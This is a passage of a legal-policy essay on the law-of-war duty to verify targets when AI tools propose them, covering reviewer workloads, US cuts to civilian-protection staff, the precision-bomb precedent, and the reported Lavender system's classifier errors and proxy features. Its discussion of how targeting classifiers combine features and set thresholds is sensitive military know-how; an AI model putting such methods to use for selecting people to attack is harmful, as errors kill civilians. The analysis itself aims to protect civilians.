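The claim that speed shortens wars may be true, but nobody can test it on the morning of a strike, and a commander could invoke it against almost any check. Pilloud and Pictet objected to the phrase "the success of military operations" for the same reason. Speed also has no military value when the target is wrong. The Joint Staff and American regional commands made this point to the US Department of Defense's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), warning that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties.

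A narrower rule than the one Human Rights Watch proposes would probably be better. An attacker could check less because of urgency, even urgency its own campaign helped create, if waiting would mean losing a specific military advantage from attacking that target. It could not check less because of the speed of its software, a daily quota or a shortage of reviewers.

### A thousand targets and twenty reviewers

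Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and a force has 20 reviewers, each working 480 minutes a day. That allows 9.6 minutes per target. If a proper check takes 60 minutes, the force needs 125 reviewers to check them all. With only 20, it must cut the number of targets to 160 a day.

The table uses the same assumptions as the launcher example: one proposed target in ten is civilian, a review of about ten minutes catches half of these mistakes, and an hour catches nine in ten. It also assumes that reviewers never reject a real target and that the force attacks everything they approve. Real reviewers may not gain this much from the extra 50 minutes.

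| Choice | Reviewers | Proposals reviewed per day | Real targets attacked | Civilian targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pace, with 9.6 minutes each | 20 | 1,000 | 900 | 50 |
| Hire more reviewers, with 60 minutes each | 125 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |
| Slow down, with 60 minutes each | 20 | 160 | 144 | 1.6 |
| Sort: 10 minutes for 60 urgent targets, 60 minutes for 150 others | 20 | 210 | 189 | 4.5 |

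If "feasible" means practically possible, a force whose targets are fixed sites must check each one for an hour, because it can still attack afterwards. It may hire more staff or slow down to do so. It may also sort its targets by urgency if the 60 urgent ones really would escape.

The weighing reading leads to a similar conclusion about hiring. With 105 more reviewers, the force would make 40 fewer attacks on civilian targets every day, and it is hard to see how their salaries could outweigh that. The case for slowing down is less clear, because the force would leave 756 real targets unattacked that day. The delay does little military harm if they are mostly depots and empty barracks, but it does a great deal if many are about to fire, in which case the force should sort its list by urgency.

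The two readings differ more when mistakes are rare. If only one proposed target in a thousand is civilian, the extra reviewers would prevent two mistaken attacks every five days. Under the weighing reading, a force could argue that the reviewers' time would save more lives elsewhere. Under the practical-possibility reading, it would have to show that the longer check adds almost nothing, which is difficult when a mistake may kill a family. Under either reading, the force would need good evidence that its error rate is so low.

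A commander could fairly answer a demand for more staff by saying that 105 more people can't be trained as reviewers on the morning of the attack. But the force can still slow down, because it can nearly always attack fewer fixed sites, however few reviewers it has.

Real attacks may proceed even faster than in the example. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in recent operations, and that xAI's language model Grok generated 2,000 of them. The attacks averaged about 1,250 targets a day, which would take 156 reviewers to check at an hour per target, although planners may have checked some of the targets long before. The Pentagon reportedly hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If the software ran all day at that rate, the same check would require 3,000 reviewers.

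A force could avoid hiring more reviewers by shortening each check. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed as a target. At that speed, one reviewer could check 1,440 proposals in an eight-hour day, and the other 19 reviewers would not be needed.

### Does the duty reach back to staffing and intelligence?

If a shortage on the day of an attack began with a decision made a year earlier, it seems artificial to look only at that day. Additional Protocol I gives some reason to look further back. Article 80 requires the parties to take "all necessary measures" to carry out their obligations, and to supervise how the orders they give for that purpose are carried out. Article 82 requires them to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The duty of constant care, customary Rule 16 and the Kosovo committee's call for an effective intelligence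 system also extend beyond the planners of a single strike.

Human rights law goes further. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, because they believed the three were about to detonate a bomb. The three had no bomb with them. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had not sufficiently allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The case concerned a police-style operation in peacetime, when the rules on killing are much stricter than in war. Its reasoning is still useful because the Court treated the emergency as partly the result of the state's own poor planning.

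There are good reasons not to define the duty as a required number of analysts. States have many uses for money, and judges are badly placed to decide whether an army should buy ambulances or hire interpreters. Armies also enter wars they did not expect. A workable duty would let a state choose its staff but require it to limit its attacks to the number those staff can check. That limit should also depend on training, since a reviewer who can't read a satellite image adds little to the check.

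Keeping intelligence records up to date also takes staff. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary in which a former target analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that internal rules required developed targets to be revalidated every three to five years. He said analysts repeatedly warned that some records had gone years without review, but their leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. This is one man's testimony, but if he is right, the agency will find it hard to argue that regular review was infeasible, because its own rules required it and it had years to do it.

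### American cuts to civilian-protection staff

The United States recently created a shortage of this kind by choice. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in August 2022 the Department of Defense adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for deeper analysis before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The department placed specialists in its regional commands, some of whom worked as "red teams" that challenged proposed strikes, and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and collect data.

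In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut the staff of the military's civilian-protection programme by 65 per cent, keep only one small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the cuts went much deeper, from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war with Iran began.

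The centre went from 40 people to nine during 2025 while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). General savings do not explain cuts on this scale. The Pentagon eliminated about 10 per cent of its civilian posts in 2025 (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*), but the civilian-protection programme lost nearly nine-tenths of its people.

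Current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers (The Intercept, 2026). The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to run the centre.

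The government has offered several reasons. Current and former officials told ProPublica, in a report carried by Defense One, that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. Elbridge Colby, the department's head of policy, told the DoD Inspector General in December 2025 that the department still complied with the law because the centre still had full-time staff. He also said that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Joint Staff added that the department already complied with federal law on civilian harm and that the plan was meant to expand those efforts.

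Some of these arguments are sound. The plan covered apologies and payments as well as checks before an attack, and American forces had fought for decades without it, so cutting it does not in itself violate Article 57. The programme also had problems before the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department told the inspector general that they struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which tasks. When the American commander in the Iran war said in May 2026 that he had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, The Intercept (2026) pointed to the defunded database. But users who tested that database before the cuts had found it unusable, though more money might have fixed it.

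The cuts make it much harder for the United States to excuse a missing check by citing a shortage of staff. Central Command had warned in writing that reducing the programme would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", so the department knew the risk. The cost was also low. Officials put all the civilian-protection work at around $80 million a year, or roughly $400,000 a post. At that rate, the 105 extra reviewers in the example would cost about $42 million a year.

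In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and the Pentagon was still exploring a partial revival at the end of August, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). The proposal would allow the regional commands to rebuild their teams. But according to Colby's memo, the 70 people would investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay victims, all of which happens after a strike.

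## Does AI raise the level of checking that the law requires?

If a shortage can reduce what a commander must do before an attack, a new capability can presumably increase it. AI gives armed forces new ways to check targets, but it also makes mistakes of its own. Lawyers, states and campaigners make four different claims about what this means for the duty to verify:

- The standard is the same whatever tool a force uses, so ordinary verification is enough. Israel takes this position.
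- The standard is the same, but it now requires more checks because AI makes more of them practicable.
- A force that has a tool which reduces mistakes at a tolerable cost must use it, and must not use a tool that increases them.
- A force that uses AI must also check the AI.

All four claims are compatible with an unchanged legal standard. They conflict only over "ordinary verification is enough", which the other three contradict if it means the checks a force made before it had AI. It could instead mean whatever checks the standard now requires. Nobody would disagree with that, but it doesn't specify what those checks are.

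### Israel's position

An article in JUSTICE says the Israeli military's procedures confine AI systems to gathering intelligence early in the "life cycle" of a target. Under these procedures, other staff later corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. The commander must treat the sensor data, image timestamps and intercepted communications as a starting point and add professional judgement. Wolf reports that Israel responded similarly to press stories about its AI systems, arguing that critics should look at the whole process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI.

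Some scholars support the legal premise. Jensen, writing about autonomous weapons, cites Rain Liivoja's view that most rules of war are "technology-neutral". He also quotes Marco Longobardo, who points out that attackers may not target civilians, whether with swords, muskets, drones or robots. Jensen concludes that the duty to take precautions contains no additional requirement for autonomous systems.

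The duty not to attack civilians can stay the same while the checks needed to meet it change. An archer could usually see the person he was shooting at, but a bomber crew at night needed a map, a navigator and someone who had checked the map.

A review that worked well for human nominations may work badly for a machine's. If 5 in 100 of the analysts' nominations are wrong and reviewers catch four of the five, one mistake gets through. If 20 in 100 of the software's nominations are wrong, the same catch rate lets four through. If the software is wrong only once in 100 nominations, the same review would let through one mistake in 500. Whether ordinary review is enough therefore depends on how often the software is wrong, which the review alone may not reveal.

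Corroboration also helps only if it draws on different evidence. If software proposes a house as a target because of a phone record, an analyst who looks up the same record adds no new evidence. Using AI only at an early stage does not help much either. The wrong location for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade entered the process early, and several later reviews missed it.

Israel's argument is strongest if the later staff build the case for each target afresh from other sources, because they then use the software only to decide where to look. It is disputed whether they do this. +972 Magazine reported that operators checked only that a person proposed by Lavender was male, but Wolf treats that report's accuracy as uncertain. The article in JUSTICE acknowledges that the speed of machine suggestions can look like a failure to exhaust all feasible means. If Israeli staff follow the procedures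 the article describes, they already do much of what the other claims would require, though the article does not mention measuring how often the software is wrong.

### More checks become practicable

The law has never set a fixed list of checks, because what is "feasible" depends on circumstances, including equipment. Blum (2011), in *On a Differential Law of War*, notes that the 1987 Red Cross commentary agreed with a delegation that compliance depended largely on the available means of detection. As those means improve, the duty to check grows without any change in the law.

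Consider a force with 3,000 buildings in its target database and 25 analysts. Comparing one entry with a recent satellite image takes two hours, so checking the whole database takes 6,000 hours, or 30 eight-hour days for the team. A force that has to fight next week can reasonably say that it can't do this. Now give the analysts software that compares all the images overnight and flags the 300 sites that seem to have changed. The analysts can examine those in three days, so the force can no longer call the check infeasible. (The software will overlook some changes, so a recent look at each building before the strike is still necessary where practicable.)

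The duty to make this comparison comes from being able to run the software, so it would also apply if analysts had drawn up the target list by hand.

There is some evidence that expectations have risen in this way. Marchant argues that technology has tightened the standard of intelligence expected of attackers over the past two decades. She also says the position is far from clear, and the tighter standard may not be one that every state can meet. States keep their targeting rules secret, which makes it hard to show that they tightened their checks because they thought the law required it.

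But a tool creates a duty only if it gives planners information they can act on in the time they have. If the software flagged 2,700 of the 3,000 buildings, the analysts would save only three days out of 30, and the full check would still be impossible before the war.

### The precedent of precision-guided weapons

Lawyers have already had a similar argument about precision bombs. According to Markham and Schmitt's *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2013), half the bombs from a Second World War B-17 typically fell more than 3,300 feet from the aiming point, and an air force needed about 9,000 bombs for a high probability of destroying one small target. During the Vietnam War, laser guidance let a single aircraft do so in one attack. Precision munitions were used in 8.8 per cent of attacks in the Gulf War of 1991, 65 per cent in the first phase of the war in Afghanistan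 in 2001 and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003. By 2013, a guidance kit for an ordinary bomb cost $22,000.

If precision-guided weapons spare bystanders, a force that owns them might be legally required to use them. Danielle Infeld raised this question in 1992, after the Gulf War, and Stuart Belt argued in 2000, after Kosovo, that a customary rule requiring them in urban areas was emerging. Others doubted it, including Lucas, a US Air Force major, whose 2003 thesis, *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage*, concluded that such a rule was unlikely to become established.

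The Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), written by an international group of experts, restates existing law and does not bind states. Rule 8 says there is "no specific obligation" to use precision-guided weapons, but that in some situations an attacker cannot comply with the ban on indiscriminate attacks, or with the duty to minimise harm to civilians, without them.

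A commander with 10 guided bombs might have 30 targets, 10 in a town and 20 in open desert. Rule 8 allows her to drop unguided bombs on the desert targets. In the town, an unguided bomb may be unlawful if a guided one would spare the flats next door. If she has used up her guided bombs in the desert, she may have to wait for more or call off the attack.

Markham and Schmitt agree with Rule 8, as might be expected, since Schmitt helped draft the manual. They reject any duty to use precision weapons whenever they are available, or always in cities, because the decision depends on the context. For instance, a commander may save scarce guided bombs for a coming battle in a city. But they write that an attack without a tool for identifying targets would be unlawful if a reasonable "warfighter" would consider the tool both helpful and feasible. They had surveillance equipment in mind, but the same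 reasoning applies to software that compares images or searches records.

By analogy, there is no general duty to use AI, but some attacks may be lawful only with its help. Scarcity is a weaker excuse for not using software than for not using bombs, because a program used on one target is still available for later battles. However, computing power and analysts' time are limited.

### Where the comparison breaks down

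Engineers can measure a bomb's accuracy on a test range, usually as the circular error probable, which is the radius of the circle within which half the bombs should land. Smoke, bad weather and evasive flying can reduce accuracy, but the test figure is still a useful guide to how accurate the bomb will be elsewhere.

The accuracy of a classifier, a program that sorts people or objects into categories, depends much more on where a force uses it. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 buildings were military objectives, and more than half of the buildings the software proposed were civilian. If 1,000 were military objectives, the same error rates would produce 900 correct proposals and 90 wrong ones, so only one in eleven would be civilian. A tool that works well around a large army base could therefore be dangerous in a quiet suburb, even with no change to the program.

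The error rates can also change. Wolf gives the example of software trained where most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may learn to treat the fighters' typical appearance or dress as a sign of a target. In a district where the civilians belong to the same group as the fighters, it may wrongly flag many more civilians.

The enemy can also change the data the software uses. Lavender reportedly treated frequent changes of phone or address as signs of membership in an armed group. Fighters who learn this can keep the same phone to avoid being flagged, and civilian families may be flagged by mistake because bombing forces them to move repeatedly.

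Mistakes are also harder to notice. A bomb that misses leaves a crater in the wrong place, but if software picks the wrong man and the bomb hits him, the attack looks like a success. The force may record him as a dead fighter and feed that record back into the software.

Guided weapons also solve a different problem: they help an attacker limit the harm around a target, but only after someone has chosen the right one. Markham and Schmitt mention two American attacks on Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan in which the weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. A wrong choice also undermines the later safeguards, because planners who think a warehouse is military won't count its destruction as harm to civilians.

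The precedent therefore supports a duty to use AI only if the force has good evidence that the tool works where the force will use it and against the enemy it will face. A brochure or a good record in another war is much weaker evidence for a classifier than for a bomb.

### Using a better tool and giving up a worse one

Wolf treats the choice between people and software as itself a precaution. If a slower method that relies only on people produces fewer false positives than a faster one with AI, choosing the slower method is a possible precaution, and the law requires it if it is feasible. Wolf also points out that AI does not necessarily make more mistakes than people. The same reasoning favours using AI where it makes fewer mistakes.

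Proponents of military AI say that it can improve targeting, reduce human error and limit civilian harm, a claim that Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe and then question in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. If a tool does prevent mistakes in a certain kind of attack, a force that has it needs a good reason to attack without it, a consequence that proponents may not welcome. Jensen argues against restrictions on autonomy, but his preferred standard for weapons with machine learning, the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best "humanly possible", leads to much the same result.

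The result of comparing methods depends on what a force counts. Suppose analysts working alone approve 100 targets a day, of which four are civilian. With software, they approve 400, of which eight are civilian. The error rate has halved, but the number of mistaken attacks per day has doubled.

Which figure matters more depends on how the force uses the extra speed. If the force would have attacked the same 1,000 real targets without the software, the software reduces total mistaken attacks from about 42 to about 20. If the software makes the list longer, the total may rise. The duty to verify applies to each target, so the software counts as an improvement under that rule in both cases. But the duty of constant care covers the whole operation, and planners who greatly extend their list should be able to explain the purpose of the extra attacks.

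A flat ban on less accurate tools would go too far. A quick, crude detector may be the only way to find a missile launcher before it fires, and a careful reviewer may be able to remove most of its mistakes. It is fairer to compare complete processes, including human review. But Wolf adds that if a method has an extremely high rate of false positives and reviewers don't correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack. In that case the force can't defend its use by pointing to the cost of a better method.

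The case for compulsory use is strongest for software that looks for reasons not to attack. Suppose a force has approved 1,000 targets, 10 of them civilian by mistake. A program that searches for signs of civilian use flags six of the 10, and also wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 real targets. If reviewers spend an hour on each of the 56, the work takes seven working days in total and may prevent six attacks on civilians. The program's false alarms take up time, but its misses leave the force no worse off, as long as reviewers don't become less careful because they have it. A program that proposes targets is riskier because its false alarms can lead to attacks on civilians.

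### Checking the AI itself

Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) makes the fullest case for a duty to check the AI itself. Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that the legal threshold is the same with or without AI, but argues that commanders who rely on AI must assess the system's reliability as well as the target. This is because software can spread outdated data quickly, and people tend to trust it too much and may be unable to see how it reached a result. In her view, having a human make the final decision doesn't satisfy the law if opaque or poorly validated software filters what that person sees.

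Gbele finds that this duty could fall under either of two requirements in Article 57, verification or the precautions an attacker must take in choosing means and methods of attack. Verification seems the better fit, since the check is meant to find out whether the information about a target is reliable.

The duty is not entirely new. A commander who relies on an informant has to ask how reliable the informant is, and software is another source of information. Pilloud and Pictet called for a serious check on the accuracy of information in 1987. Wolf says that the first possible precaution with systems like Lavender is to establish their false-positive rate, because the force needs that figure to decide whether it may use the system at all and which further precautions are worth taking.

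Gbele and Jensen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jensen denies that the law has any extra requirement for autonomous weapons, but he also says that states may not use one that cannot apply the required precautions. He relies on legal reviews to establish whether a weapon can do so, with further reviews if a system changes as it learns. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires such reviews for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers still debate whether decision-support AI falls into any of these categories. If it doesn't, a force could buy a targeting program without the legal review it would give a new rifle, and any required checks would have to come from the duty to verify.

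A brigade commander can't audit a machine-learning system, but the armed force can do that technical work for her, just as she relies on others to test bomb fuses. It can give her the results in a form she can use, including the conditions in which the software fails. If she knows that nobody has tested the software for the kind of target she is considering, she should ask for other evidence.

A harder problem is that testing may not be enough. Human Rights Watch says that formal methods and simulations can only partially assess AI systems, and that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system without sufficiently understanding how it behaves. That seems too broad if it covers every use. A force could still treat the output of a poorly understood program like an anonymous tip, which may justify looking at a building but not attacking it. The force shouldn't count the program's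 score as evidence that the target is lawful until it knows how often such scores are wrong.

### What states have said

States have agreed on general principles more readily than on particular checks. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI. That life cycle includes development and testing as well as use, so the resolution gives some support to a duty to check the AI. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not create binding duties, and this affirmation does not specify what the law requires at each stage.

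The resolution also invited states to submit their views, which the Secretary-General summarised in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Ukraine, which uses military AI in its defence against Russia, wrote that it understood the technology's potential and the significant risks of misuse, especially in the military sphere. Israel stressed that the concept of AI can be interpreted in different ways, and that states may refine their interpretations over time. This ambiguity is a reason to be careful with special rules for AI, but a duty to check the source of information about a target can apply without a definition of AI. In a 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, Israel said that such systems may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity.

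In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 167 to five, with five abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Iran was among those that abstained. The vote was about continuing a discussion at the UN, so it doesn't show that the states that opposed it reject precautions when they use AI. The United States, for example, accepts the duty to verify in its own legal manual.

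Two strands of American policy are in tension. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, argued that new technologies could significantly improve how armed forces apply the law of war. According to Jensen, who quotes him, Ney saw human control as a useful means to that end but not an end in itself. By early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and create an "AI-first" force, in a statement that Gbele quotes. Ney's argument depends on the technology working as well as he hoped, which the United States will find harder to show if the barriers Hegseth removes include slow and thorough testing.

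### Unequal burdens

If better equipment brings more duties, advanced forces will have to make checks that their enemies do not have to make. Blum asks whether that is desirable. Treaties on trade and the environment often expect more of rich states, while the law of war generally applies the same rules to both sides. She mentions a small exception for prisoners of war. Their quarters must be as good as those of the captor's own troops in the same area, so prisoners of a rich army may live better than prisoners of a poor one.

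Blum doubts that stricter duties for the strong would necessarily reduce suffering. Weaker enemies might exploit these duties, which might also affect how willing states are to go to war. She concludes that the overall humanitarian effect cannot be predicted in general. She also reports complaints that critics hold American forces to a higher standard than the law requires. For example, American counterinsurgency doctrine told troops to accept more risk to protect civilians because killing civilians helped insurgents recruit. Some observers then treated this strategic choice as a legal or moral duty.

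These concerns apply less to verification than to proportionality, Blum's main example. A stricter proportionality rule could let fighters protect themselves by moving in among civilians, since attacking them would more often be unlawful. Checking whether a building is a barracks does not protect an actual barracks in this way. The check may delay the attack, and an enemy can exploit delay, but the feasibility standard already allows for targets that would escape.

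The burden is also smaller than the number of checks suggests. The force with image-comparison software in the earlier example has to check 3,000 buildings, but this takes three days of its analysts' time, while a poorer force might spend longer checking 300.

Another objection is that armed forces may avoid buying protective tools if owning them creates a duty to use them. The history of guided bombs suggests that this fear is exaggerated, at least for tools that also help win wars. Air forces went from using guided bombs in under a tenth of attacks to about two-thirds within 12 years, while lawyers were debating whether their use was compulsory. The air forces wanted weapons that hit the target, and the possible legal duty evidently didn't deter them.

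The fear is more realistic for tools that mainly protect civilians, such as maps of where families are sheltering. These offer fewer military benefits, and the American cuts to civilian-protection staff show how easily such work can lose support. Reading "available" to include tools that a force owns but has chosen not to switch on would remove one incentive to leave them unused, but a force could still refuse to buy them.

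### Is there a duty to buy?

Most authorities say that AI does not raise the level of checking the law requires. Markham and Schmitt describe the battlefield as "come as you are" and deny that states must acquire precision weapons. Blum notes that the 1987 commentary does not mention a duty to develop or acquire means of detection. Kevin Jon Heller disagrees with Blum about what the law should be. In his reply, also titled *On a Differential Law of War* (2011), he argues that Blum's own analysis supports requiring strong states to spend more than weak ones on buying and using precision weapons.

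Heller's proposal has some appeal for AI because software that was expensive to develop may be cheap to copy. But the proposal would be difficult to apply, because a court would have to decide which of many untested products a state should have bought. A bad choice could make targeting worse. A duty to buy could also help vendors sell tools by citing accuracy figures that the tools don't achieve in war.

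A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. A force need not buy AI, but if it buys a system that proposes targets, it must also pay for the testing, data and reviewers needed to use it lawfully. "Come as you are" may excuse a force for lacking a tool, but not for using one it has no means of checking, since it can leave that tool switched off.

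## What must be checked at each stage when AI proposes a target?

In *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, Renato Wolf divides verification into stages, since a civilian can get onto a target list at any of them. The force first decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack and chooses a method for sorting people into that class. It then chooses which features to look for and what score is high enough. The software and its reviewers sort the candidates, and finally someone has to find the person on the list. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because otherwise a force could work carefully at one stage and then lawfully undo that work by being careless at the next.

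### The two accounts of Lavender

Wolf uses Lavender and the tracking program Where's Daddy? as a running example. *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. They said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely that person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and that it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

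About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. The remaining review took 20 seconds, and the officer checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. Once Where's Daddy? showed that the man was at home, the air force bombed the house.

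The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people whom officers may attack. Under their directives, analysts must examine each target independently.

Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had said earlier. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation in February 2023 about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. A scoring tool of this kind therefore very probably existed before the war. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that does what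 Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not confirm any other technical details.

How officers used it in October 2023 is much less certain. +972 Magazine's sources are anonymous, and their dates are hard to reconcile. They say the general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, but one of them says the mass bombing of junior fighters took place only in the first week or two.

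Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both sides may be telling the truth, with the army describing what the tools are for and how the procedure should work, and the officers describing what people did under pressure after the Hamas attack of 7 October. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He also points out that the air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, but this was before the date the officers give for Lavender's approval, so it is evidence only of haste in general. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in the comments that Elliott had treated anonymous claims as fact. The criticism is fair, though Elliott's explanation is still plausible. Wolf uses the reported account only as an illustration, which is probably the best use for it.

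### Deciding who may be attacked

If the force wrongly defines who is a lawful target, accurate software makes matters worse, because it will find more of the wrong people. The IDF treat any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target, and Schmitt and Schauss agree in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019). The ICRC counts only members with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting, so on its view an accountant in Hamas's military wing is a civilian for targeting purposes. Neither view makes someone a target merely for working in civil defence under the Hamas government.

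Wolf sees little sign that states use AI to decide which classes are lawful targets, and concludes that this stage needs the same checks as it would without AI. That seems right for the decision itself, but someone then has to turn the class into training examples, and the examples can fail to match it. One of +972 Magazine's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Lawyers may therefore approve attacks on members of the military wing while the software looks for people whose phone use resembles that of civil defence workers. To catch this, a lawyer and an analyst would need to compare the training examples with the written definition and remove those that do not fit.

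The same problem can arise with buildings. Human Rights Watch lists the categories of target that Gospel reportedly proposes, including the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets". Intelligence analysts quoted in the press say power targets are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is accurate, the whole category fails the test in Article 52, and checking each building's address and occupants would not make the attacks lawful.

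### Choosing a method of classification

A soldier can classify a person by sight, an analyst can do it from a file, and software can do it with a reviewer's help. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Israeli officers used to build a file on each person they meant to kill at home, cross-checking the evidence that he was a senior member and finding out where he lived and when he would be there. This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the army reportedly decided to target every member of the military wing, whatever his rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," one officer said, because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

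According to this account, the army relied most on software for the people it knew least about. A method that works for well-documented commanders may put many civilians on the target list when a force applies it to junior fighters, about whom it has little data. The force can detect this problem by testing the available methods on the same group of people and comparing the results.

Armed forces should also test their older methods, because analysts put civilians on target lists long before Lavender. Journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, whose work Just Security discusses, investigated more than 100 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians. Some of the victims were near a real target, but many seem to have died because flawed or outdated intelligence led the coalition to mistake civilians for fighters.

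The type of machine learning also matters. In supervised learning, developers usually give the software labelled examples of both groups, here fighters and civilians. Articles of War, a blog published at West Point, the US military academy, describes Lavender as supervised learning. Human Rights Watch thinks it uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which only suspected fighters are labelled and the rest of the population is not. If so, the software had no confirmed examples of civilians to learn from, including the civilians who most resemble fighters.

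A force can investigate a sample of the people it flags and learn how good the software's guesses are, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh on the method when it says that this process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But the force does have to investigate them, because it cannot work out from the training data how many civilians the software wrongly flags if nobody knows who in the data is a civilian.

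### Features that stand in for being a fighter

Suppose a force may attack certain people because they are carrying munitions for an armed group. If software can detect that they are doing this, it can identify them by the fact that makes them lawful targets. Usually it can't detect that fact and has to rely on a proxy, a feature that lawful targets tend to have but that isn't the reason they may be attacked. Wolf's example is a uniform. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is only a sign that they do. In a war between two regular armies, the sign is so reliable that an attacker can practically ignore the exceptions.

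Fighters in Gaza mostly wear no uniform, so software has to identify them by combining many weaker signs. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Whether Lavender uses these features is unknown.

Weak signs can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose 3 per cent of a population are fighters, and a feature is three times as common among fighters as among everyone else. Someone with that feature has only an 8 per cent chance of being a fighter. Each further feature of the same strength triples the odds if it is independent of the others, so three features raise the chance to 46 per cent and five raise it to 88 per cent.

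Real features are rarely independent. Consider a teacher whose brother is a fighter. The two are in the same chat group, call each other often and appear in each other's photographs. The teacher visits his brother's flat and uses his old phone. All five features arise because the men are brothers, so together they may be hardly better evidence than one alone. Software that treats them as independent would put the probability that the teacher is a fighter at 88 per cent, when the right figure could be close to 8 per cent. Better software can learn that such features go together, but only from data that include enough confirmed civilians who are brothers of fighters.

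Even when the software combines the features correctly, some doubt remains about whether a person is a fighter. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter, so one in ten such people is not. For someone who shows nine, the probability may be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which feature is missing.

+972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communication patterns resembled those of fighters. Planners can look for such mistakes before they use a feature by asking who besides fighters would show it. Displaced families often change address, for instance, and doctors who sleep wherever they are working may do so just as often. If the software gives high scores to people the force already knows to be doctors or displaced parents,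 the force should drop the feature or add another that separates them from fighters.

### Setting the threshold

Not every fighter shows every feature, so a force that requires a full match will miss many fighters. Wolf imagines a system in which a person who matches fully has a 99 per cent chance of being a fighter, but only half of all fighters match fully. Lowering the threshold finds more of the remaining fighters but also flags more civilians.

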